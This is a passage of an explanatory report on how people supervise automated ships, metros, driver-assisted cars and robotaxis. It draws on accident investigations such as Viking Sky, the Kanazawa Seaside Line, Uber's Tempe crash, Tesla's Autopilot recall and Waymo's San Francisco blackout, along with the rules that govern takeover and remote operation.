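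On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was in a storm off Hustadvika on the Norwegian coast with 1,374 people on board. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), the diesel generators in use all had too little lubricating oil in their sump tanks. As the ship pitched and rolled, the oil probably moved about so much that the pumps lost their supply, the Norwegian Maritime Authority explains in *Supply of lubrication oil in heavy weather*. A low-pressure alarm sounded, and shortly afterwards the engines shut down automatically. The ship lost all power and therefore propulsion and steering.

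The blackout left the ship without propulsion for 39 minutes before the crew got it moving at between 1 and 5 knots, as Humpert reported for the shipping news site gCaptain. By then it had come within about a ship's length of running aground, and the investigators concluded that it would have run aground if propulsion had returned any later. Helicopters lifted 479 people off the ship, one at a time, according to Insurance Journal's *Engine Failure on Luxury Cruise Ship* (2019).

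The shutdown protected the engines, since a large diesel that runs without oil pressure soon destroys its bearings, but it put the ship in serious danger. An override might have given the crew a few more minutes of power. It could also have wrecked the engines and left the crew with nothing to restart, so keeping them running would not necessarily have been safer.

The redundancy failed. A standby generator offers little protection when the fault that stopped the others affects it too. Suppose three generators each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a storm. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together in one storm in a billion. If the same low oil level stops all three whenever the sea is rough enough, the chance can be as high as 1 in 1,000.

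The alarms also gave the crew little time. The tanks' level alarms had not gone off, according to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Press release Viking Sky*, and the low-pressure alarm came only shortly before the shutdown. To prevent the blackout, someone needed to connect the weather forecast with the oil levels and top up the tanks beforehand. A faster response or an extra person watching the pressure gauge would not have replaced this anticipatory oversight.

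NSIA's investigation found that the design of the sump tanks did not comply with SOLAS and recommended that the shipbuilder, Fincantieri, check whether other ships had the same problem. NSIA also contended that the ship should not have sailed, according to The Maritime Executive's *Report Contends Viking Sky Was Non-Compliant and Should Not Have Sailed* (2024). The Norwegian Maritime Authority said in *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* that it did not endorse some of the conclusions and recommendations, but both bodies agree that the root cause was too little oil in the tanks.

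### Ships with their operators ashore

*Viking Sky* had a crew to restart its engines, but a cargo ship controlled from land may not. IMO's code for such ships, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), appears in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The code applies only to cargo ships and the remote operations centres that control them. It took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory code, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

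A mandatory version of IMO's safety code for autonomous ships is several years away. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a working group should meet in December 2026 to plan a period of gathering experience. IMO then expects to start work on the mandatory text in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Its road map includes a check on whether the text is mature enough, which could change the 2032 date.

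Under the code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and can intervene when necessary. The master can be ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. Equipment should prevent the ship from being controlled from two locations at once. The switch that overrides automatic navigation should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides.

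The code recommends that remote operators hold qualifications no lower than those required of seafarers, with further training in remote operation. They should practise emergencies and help validate the system before it receives its certificates. While on duty, they should know which functions they can control, whether the connection is working, and when the ship has gone outside the conditions it was designed for. They should also always be able and prepared to take over automated functions. This is close to supervised operation, even though the code defines "autonomous" systems as those that work without human intervention under specified conditions.

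If the ship goes outside its permitted conditions, it should enter a fallback state, such as a reduced level of operation, and notify the operators. A lost connection can be a reason to do so. Designers have to show that the fallback state does not create an intolerable risk, and may need to provide more than one. They should also consider events that affect several systems at once. *Viking Sky* is a good test case for both recommendations because stopping the engines could not serve as a fallback near that coast, and one cause disabled every generator in use. Under the code, a crewless ship should be able to drop anchor remotely or automatically, though an anchor may not hold in a storm.

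The engine-room practice of escalating alarms also continues. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second one should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship. The alarm ashore matters more when nobody is aboard to hear the others.

Under the code, operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation and take control, but the code doesn't specify how long that is or limit how many ships one person may handle. A centre needs a separate manning document for each ship and an approved plan for covering all of them. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require reassessing the assumptions behind that approval.

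Suppose one operator supervises four ships, each of which raises an alarm about twice a day, and each alarm takes 15 minutes to handle. If the alarms are independent, the chance that another ship will raise one during those 15 minutes is about 1 in 16. With eight alarms a day in total, this happens roughly every two days. It would happen much more often in a storm that hit several ships together. For such overlaps, the code recommends that operators be able to hand a ship's alarms to another workstation, which works only if someone there is free to take them.

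It also recommends designing watchkeeping duties to keep people attentive, but does not explain how. The vigilance experiments give little reason to think that people will stay more attentive watching a screen ashore than looking out from the bridge.

### Grades of automation on metros

Metro drivers gave up their tasks in stages. The standard IEC 62290, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, divides them into grades of automation, usually abbreviated to GoA:

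| Grade | Name | What people on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | On-sight operation | The driver does everything, without automatic protection |
| GoA1 | Non-automated operation | The driver drives, with equipment that guards against unsafe speeds or routes |
| GoA2 | Semi-automated operation | The train accelerates and brakes automatically; the driver watches the track and handles departure |
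| GoA3 | Driverless operation | Nobody watches the track from the front; an attendant on board may handle doors and emergencies |
| GoA4 | Unattended operation | No operating staff need be on board |

The largest change in oversight comes between GoA2 and GoA3. A GoA2 driver supervises a system that does most of the driving, and can stop the train if they see something on the line. At GoA3 the attendant may be in the middle of a crowded carriage, so the system can no longer rely on someone watching the line from the front. GoA4 trains also run without an attendant who could calm passengers, put out a small fire or restart a stalled train.

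A companion standard, IEC 62267, sets out safety requirements for the two highest grades on tracks closed to other traffic. It starts with the hazards that the absence of a driver creates and gives safeguards against them. The transport authority and the safety regulator then decide which safeguards a particular line needs. In an unattended system, the driver's main tasks pass to equipment and people roughly as follows:

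| Driver's task | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Keep to a safe speed and distance | Automatic train protection |
| Start, drive and stop the train | Automatic train operation |
| Watch for people and objects | Fences and platform doors, or sensors that detect an intrusion and stop trains |
| Close doors and check that nobody is trapped | Door sensors and interlocks that prevent departure |
| Notice smoke, a derailment or a defect | Detectors on the train, and reports from passengers |
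| Speak to passengers | Intercoms and cameras linked to the control centre |
| Recover or evacuate a stopped train | Remote commands from the control centre, then crews who travel to the train |

The standard allows either platform doors or intrusion detection. Doors prevent most falls, while detection systems stop the train after someone has fallen. A train travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 139 metres to stop, so if a person falls 50 metres ahead of it, neither a detection system nor a driver could stop it in time. Vancouver and Nuremberg nevertheless run unattended trains with detection systems instead of platform doors. Doors protect people better than a driver could, but the argument for detection is that it may match a driver, at lower cost than doors and without rebuilding old platforms.

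The last row of the table is easy to neglect because a stationary train is usually safe at first, but it becomes less safe as passengers get hot, frightened or ill. When two failures halted Vancouver's SkyTrain for hours in July 2014, some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the track. A recovery crew therefore also has limited time to intervene, though much more than there is to prevent a collision.

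### The train that went the wrong way

Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line runs crewless five-car trains on rubber tyres. On 1 June 2019, a train due to leave its terminus at Shin-Sugita at 20:15 set off backwards and hit the buffer at the end of the track. Seventeen of the 25 passengers were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to a broken cable that had no visible effect until the train had to change direction.

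Two cables, one for outbound and one for inbound, carried the direction of travel to the motor controller. During normal running one of them was always live, and the motors drove the train in that cable's direction. If neither was live, the controller used the last direction in its memory.

The outbound cable had rubbed against the unprotected edge of a steel rail inside the train until its insulation wore through. It broke during an outbound trip that left Shin-Sugita at 19:15, but the train kept going the right way because the memory still held "outbound". On the return trip, the inbound cable worked normally and changed the memory to "inbound". At Shin-Sugita, the station equipment commanded the train to switch back to outbound, which turned off the inbound cable. With both cables dead, the memory stayed at "inbound" and the motors drove the train towards the buffer.

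Before departure, the station equipment checked the train's direction from the cables that select the driving desk at the front of the train, and these had switched correctly. The original design would have reported the state of the cables leading to the motors, and that check could have caught the real error. The company and the manufacturer changed the design during review because a train that had to back up after stopping slightly too far forward would have reported a direction that conflicted with its command, causing a false error.

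A further protection, against trains that overrun the terminus, did not take effect in time. Once the train was set to go outbound, it picked up its speed signals through the antenna at its outbound end, about 24.6 metres from the start of the overrun section. The train had only about 24.5 metres of clear track behind it, so the signals allowed it to travel at 40 km/h all the way to the buffer. It hit at about 25 km/h, although the buffer was designed for impacts of no more than 10 km/h. The recorder shows the speed dropping before the brake pressure rose, so the collision seems to have slowed the train more than the brakes did.

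A driver could probably have prevented the accident. The train began to move at 20:14:57 and reached its top speed 8 seconds later. If it accelerated steadily at 0.8 metres per second squared and its emergency brake could slow it at 1 metre per second squared, a driver who braked 5 seconds after departure would have let it roll 10 metres and needed another 8 to stop, leaving more than 6 metres to spare. A driver facing outbound would surely have noticed within those 5 seconds that the train was moving the wrong way. The two dispatchers, who were monitoring every train and station, received no alarm before departure and had almost no chance of preventing the accident.

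The time available was far longer if measured from the broken cable. The train's event recorder registered the loss of the outbound signal, the first detectable sign, during the earlier trip, at least 32 minutes before the accident. No alarm or interlock used this information, although a simple automatic check could have detected that both direction cables were dead on a moving train and either stopped it or alerted the control centre.

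The arrangements that replaced a driver worked better after the crash. A passenger used the call button to tell the dispatchers what had happened, and they stopped all trains. Station staff boarded at 20:18, about 3 minutes after the collision, and rescuers had taken out all the injured passengers by 20:56. But Shin-Sugita was one of only three staffed stations on the line, so passengers could have waited longer for help if the crash had happened elsewhere.

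The line reopened with drivers on board (grape Japan, 2019). The company returned to unattended running at the end of August 2019, after modifying the trains to stop if the direction circuit failed. In February 2020, the safety board published an interim report with measures against cable damage and wrong-way running. In its final report, the board criticised the whole design process because the company, the train manufacturer and the equipment manufacturer had not sufficiently checked that they understood the specifications in the same way. A driver might have compensated for that misunderstanding for years without anyone discovering it.

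### An operator on call and nobody on board

Unattended metros can be very dependable in ordinary service. The company that owns the Copenhagen Metro has typically reported that about 98% to 99% of its planned service ran. This figure measures a share of the timetable rather than the uptime of any one machine, but it shows how much recovery time matters. On a line that runs 20 hours a day, 1% is 12 minutes. If a train blocks both directions and the only person who can move it needs 15 minutes to get there, that incident alone brings the day below 99%.

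A ship's on-call engineer has a much shorter journey than staff sent to an unattended metro train, and usually arrives with tools, spare parts and knowledge of that engine room. SOLAS can therefore leave diagnosis and repair to a person, provided automatic systems handle the first few minutes. Nobody on an unattended metro train can do this work, so the operator has to prevent more faults through design and send staff to deal with the rest. The train can normally stop and wait for them, whereas *Viking Sky* could not wait and survived because its crew were already on board.

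A crewless cargo ship would lack both advantages, because it may have no safe place to stop and its engineer could be hundreds of miles away. Fewer people are at risk with no passengers or crew on board, but a drifting ship can still hit another vessel or spill its fuel. Its designers would need machinery that keeps working through faults that engineers on board now get up at night to repair.

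## Cars that a driver must supervise

The driver of a car with driver assistance is already at the controls, whereas a ship's on-call engineer may take ten minutes to reach a fault. But the driver may have only a few seconds to act, often without any alarm.

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The important boundary for oversight is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, watching the road throughout for hazards the car misses. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions. The driver may look away but remains on call, and must respond to a takeover request by resuming control within a stated time. A level 4 car needs no driver within the conditions it was designed for, though companies have tested such cars with an operator who supervises as a level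 2 driver would.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an automated driving system that Uber was developing towards level 4. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

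| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelled at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, not in its path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
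| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay before braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelled at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Began to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car's sensors detected the woman in good time. But Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, either stationary or moving along the next lane, as she walked across the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

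Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking at 7 metres per second squared could not prevent the collision, the car would not brake hard to lessen the impact.

When the delay began, the car was roughly 22 metres from the woman. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 metres per second squared, above Uber's limit but slightly below the 9 that police found the car could achieve on that road. Even braking at 7 from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to less than 20 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so its system could not have braked that hard immediately.

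The Volvo came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found on a test track that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

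The operator was the main safeguard because the Volvo's automatic braking was off. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

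About 19 minutes earlier, the car had sounded an alert that its automated system was disengaging, and the same operator took control 3 seconds later. She could respond quickly to an alarm, but as in the vigilance experiments, the difficulty was noticing a failure that came without one.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road from the driver's seat and one to record unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which also allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB considered the second operator a safeguard because that person could spot a hazard and remind the first operator of their duties. A second person would probably also have discouraged the first from watching television.

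Uber could have discovered from its inward-facing cameras that operators were using phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. They usually did so after someone reported a possible violation, and they found 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

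Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car and the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The company had removed the one-second delay and added a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

A carmaker that sells driver assistance to the public has much less control over who supervises it than Uber, which could select, train and film its operators. Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, combines cruise control with automatic steering. In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating 11 crashes involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles.

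By the time NHTSA upgraded the investigation in 2022, it had found that in the crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although every car had registered hands on the steering wheel. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute, and four gave none at all. Most of these drivers had apparently satisfied the check meant to keep them attentive.

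NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, as it explains in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It set many aside because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these:

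| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These figures come only from crashes, so they leave out every occasion when a driver noticed the hazard and intervened. They show that many drivers who crashed had time to act, but not how often Autopilot drivers fail to do so.

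NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Compared with other level 2 systems, Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with permissive operating capabilities. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its automatic steering. The other systems tested let the driver steer and then resumed assistance. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

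It could also confuse them. In 55 crashes, the driver seemed to have cancelled the automatic steering by accident while cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the crash came less than 5 seconds later. Such a driver may believe they are supervising the automatic steering after it has turned off, so nobody is steering the car.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles for a software update. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) accepts that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" but also states that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA describes in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

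- An optional setting let drivers activate Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting on, accidentally overriding the steering also cancelled cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
- The car demanded more attention when approaching traffic controls away from highways.
- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
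- On two models, attention warnings became larger and moved higher up the screen.

Tesla designed its automatic steering for controlled-access highways, but the remedy did not restrict Autopilot to those roads. Tesla instead tried to get drivers to supervise more carefully.

### Evidence on whether the remedy worked

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate. Its preliminary analysis found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of traction and five followed an accidental steering override. When NHTSA's testers obscured the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull setting was also off by default in cars that received the update, and a driver could change it while driving.

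These findings give good reason to doubt the remedy, but the 20 crashes do not show that it failed, because the crash rate also depends on the miles driven. Suppose Autopilot previously had 40 such crashes per billion miles. Twenty crashes in the next billion miles would mean the rate had halved, while 20 in 250 million miles would mean it had doubled. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow the two crash rates to be compared.

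By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how well the update works. An October 2026 timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* lists the opening of the inquiry but no result.

More recent investigations mostly concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a separate Tesla system that also requires constant supervision by the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded one of them to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a recall, and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD recognises when glare, dust or other conditions impair its cameras, and whether it warns the driver properly.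 Digital Trends reports that the upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. At level 2, the driver is responsible for noticing a hazard even if the car gives no warning.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, despite cones, flares and emergency lights. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on. If his account is correct, neither FSD nor the driver monitoring prevented the kind of crash that led to NHTSA's first investigation five years earlier.

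A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths and noted that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. FSD and Autopilot are different products, so a crash involving one cannot directly show whether the recall fixed the other.

Legal responsibility can also be shared. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

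### How a car checks its driver

The oldest common method of monitoring drivers measures steering torque, the small turning force that a hand applies to the wheel. It can detect whether someone is touching the wheel, but not where they are looking, so a driver reading a message with one hand on the wheel may pass the check. Touch sensors in the rim detect a hand more reliably but have the same weakness.

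A camera that follows the driver's eyes and head comes closer to measuring attention than a steering torque sensor does. It can detect a driver who looks down at a phone or closes their eyes, but it can miss one who faces the road while thinking about something else. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the company's camera-based monitoring does not activate when something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. If a car falls back on steering torque in those conditions, it is using the weaker check.

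Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two crashes from 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Ford SUVs using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and the two crashes killed three people. The journalist David Shepardson reported that neither driver tried to brake.

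The NTSB found that Ford's monitoring did not effectively reduce distraction and disengagement. According to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag, the NTSB said the Philadelphia driver failed to respond because of alcohol, speeding and probable distraction by a phone. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers turn off automatic emergency braking and set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit. Ford replied that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This does not really answer the criticism, because a car whose level 2 system works as designed can still crash if the driver is not watching.

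Most cars escalate their warnings, typically from a message on the screen to a sound and then a more urgent alarm. A driver can stop the sequence by looking up or moving the wheel, then go back to what they were doing. In about the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 23 times, but only seven of these glances lasted 3 seconds or more. A camera set to warn her after 3 seconds would not have been triggered by the other 16.

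The length of the permitted glance matters even more just before a crash. The Tempe operator looked down 6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking had to begin about 2 seconds before it.

| Warning after looking away for | Time left before impact | Time left to start full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 second |
| 5 seconds | 1 second | None |

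A five-second limit would have produced a warning just as the driver looked up anyway. A shorter limit gives drivers more time, but it produces more warnings for harmless glances, and drivers may learn to ignore them.

The last step, lock-out, removes the feature from drivers who repeatedly fail the checks. According to NHTSA's description of the Tesla remedy, a driver lost Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car had a working cabin camera. Each disengagement followed three strikes, so a suspension could take 9 or 15 strikes. The penalty may make drivers behave better on later trips, but it can't help a driver who has already fallen asleep. Switching off the assistance at that point would be dangerous because nobody would be steering.

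### The UN rules and the ten-second takeover

Two United Nations regulations specify what a car should do when its driver is inattentive. They apply in countries that have adopted them, including EU countries, but not in the United States.

UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers level 2 systems. The original version requires the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and their eyes are on the road. Except at very low speeds, the car must give a first warning within about 5 seconds of the start of either lapse. If the driver does not respond, the warnings escalate to a demand to take direct control, and eventually the car must stop itself. After prolonged inattention, the system must be unavailable for the rest of the trip. Checking hands and eyes separately would catch a driver who keeps one hand on the wheel while reading a phone, if each glance is long enough.

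UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver does not have to watch the road, so the car checks whether they are available to take over.

The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. It must give a warning unless it has detected at least two different kinds of sign within the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. The regulation is meant to let a driver watch a film and still pass these checks, but a sleeping driver should fail them.

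After issuing a takeover request, the car keeps driving. Within 4 seconds, it must intensify the request and add a warning that the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a tug on the seat belt. If the driver does not take over, the car can begin a minimum risk manoeuvre 10 seconds after the request began, or sooner if there is a severe fault. During the manoeuvre, it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If the car knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the permitted road, it must issue the request early enough to stop before getting there.

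At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds between the request and the manoeuvre. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, for a total of about 524 metres. If a driver falls asleep just after passing the availability checks, 30 seconds can elapse before the warning, 15 more before the request and another 10 before the manoeuvre. The car travels almost 2 kilometres in that time and must be able to drive itself safely for the whole distance, which a level 2 car is not designed to do.

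Ten seconds is more than enough for most drivers in experiments to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing a task that made them look away, and responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover.

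An average takeover time is a poor guide to the slowest drivers, however. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take over in a driving simulator without time pressure, they took between about 2 and almost 26 seconds. Some of them might have hurried in an emergency, but people in a simulator are also usually awake and expecting something to happen, so drivers on the road could be slower. Drivers may also resume control before they understand the traffic around them, which a takeover time doesn't measure.

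If a fleet issues 50,000 takeover requests a day and drivers do not answer 1% of them within 10 seconds, 500 cars a day will start slowing down, possibly in a live motorway lane. This minimum risk manoeuvre makes a late response much less dangerous, but the company still has to keep such stops rare.

A takeover request also works only when the car detects that the driver needs to take over. In Tempe, the software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. A driver who had been allowed to look away could not have avoided the crash, even with perfect reactions. Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to brake or steer automatically when a collision is imminent. A level 3 car has to detect sudden hazards itself, and the driver can help only with problems that develop more slowly.

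### Do supervised systems reduce crashes?

Manufacturers argue that a system that never gets tired, backed by a driver who can handle unusual situations, should crash less often than a driver alone. Tesla has published crash rates to support this. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.29 million miles for Teslas driven without it. It put the US average at one per 670,000 miles, which would make driving with Autopilot more than ten times as safe as the average.

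Much of that advantage seems to come from how Tesla counts crashes. NHTSA notes that Tesla's rates typically include only crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. Only 18% of crashes reported to US police in 2021 set off an airbag. If that percentage applies to the US average, there is one airbag crash every 3.7 million miles, and Autopilot's advantage falls from about 10.6 times to 1.9 times. This correction is rough because Tesla also counts crashes in which only the belts tightened.

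The comparison is still not fair, because people mostly use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. If a typical Autopilot mile were half as risky as an average mile even without the system, the remaining advantage would almost disappear. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot removes differences between makes of car, but not between roads. Drivers may also switch the system off when conditions get difficult, so the riskiest miles would be counted as manual driving.

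The crash counts are incomplete. Tesla's cars report crashes over the mobile network, so Tesla may not hear of one if there is no signal or the antenna breaks. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had not received reports over the network. Most other manufacturers rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so their totals may be even less complete. A simple comparison could therefore make Tesla look worse than its competitors, but NHTSA says it did not rely on one.

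The television station KVIA, citing the NTSB, reported that no federal rule requires level 2 systems to record data during a crash. After the Ford investigations, the NTSB recommended requirements for crash recording and automatic crash notification. Better crash records would still need to be matched with mileage driven on the same types of road, in similar weather and by comparable drivers.

Independent evidence is less favourable to the manufacturers. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, reported little evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes. Its earlier research found much stronger evidence for automatic emergency braking, which reduced collisions with the vehicle in front by about half. That feature can work when the driver does all the steering, so its success is not evidence that cars become safer when drivers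 only supervise.

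## Robotaxis and their remote staff

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so it can't hand control to a driver in an uncertain situation. It has to carry on, stop, or contact an operator at a remote centre. One evening in December 2025, hundreds of cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, needed an operator at about the same time.

### The San Francisco blackout

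On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across roughly a third of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may still request a confirmation check from an operator before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than the operators could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

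Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, described the outage at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, which The Voice of San Francisco covered. Early in the outage, the cars crossed dark junctions without much trouble. As it continued into the evening, they met more dark signals and sent more requests. Answers took longer, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The power company's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic. Waymo then suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service the next afternoon.

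Just over 800 robotaxis entered the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., according to a Waymo spokesperson. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is about two stops per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

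SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold, a city spokesperson said in Futurism's *Beta Tested*. The city got through after the mayor contacted Waymo's executives himself.

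CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports a second explanation for the stranded cars: the mobile network failed and they lost contact with their base. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, argued there that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and that regulators had caused the problem by requiring one. The network can't have failed everywhere, though some cars may well have lost their connection. Requests can only pile up if they reach the operators, and Waymo itself told the hearing that its system was overwhelmed.

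Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. He thought the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. He added in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

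Waymo said at the hearing that it had not stopped immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. It accepted responsibility for the poor communication with the city. Its main technical fix was an update that gives cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions with fewer checks. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders. By March, it had added training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems.

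Both of California's robotaxi regulators looked into the outage. Later accounts by the Assembly and SFCTA give figures for the disruption, and neither contradicts Waymo's explanation of a backlog. In January, a judge reprimanded Waymo for refusing to disclose the number of stoppages, which it had called a trade secret.

### How remote assistance works

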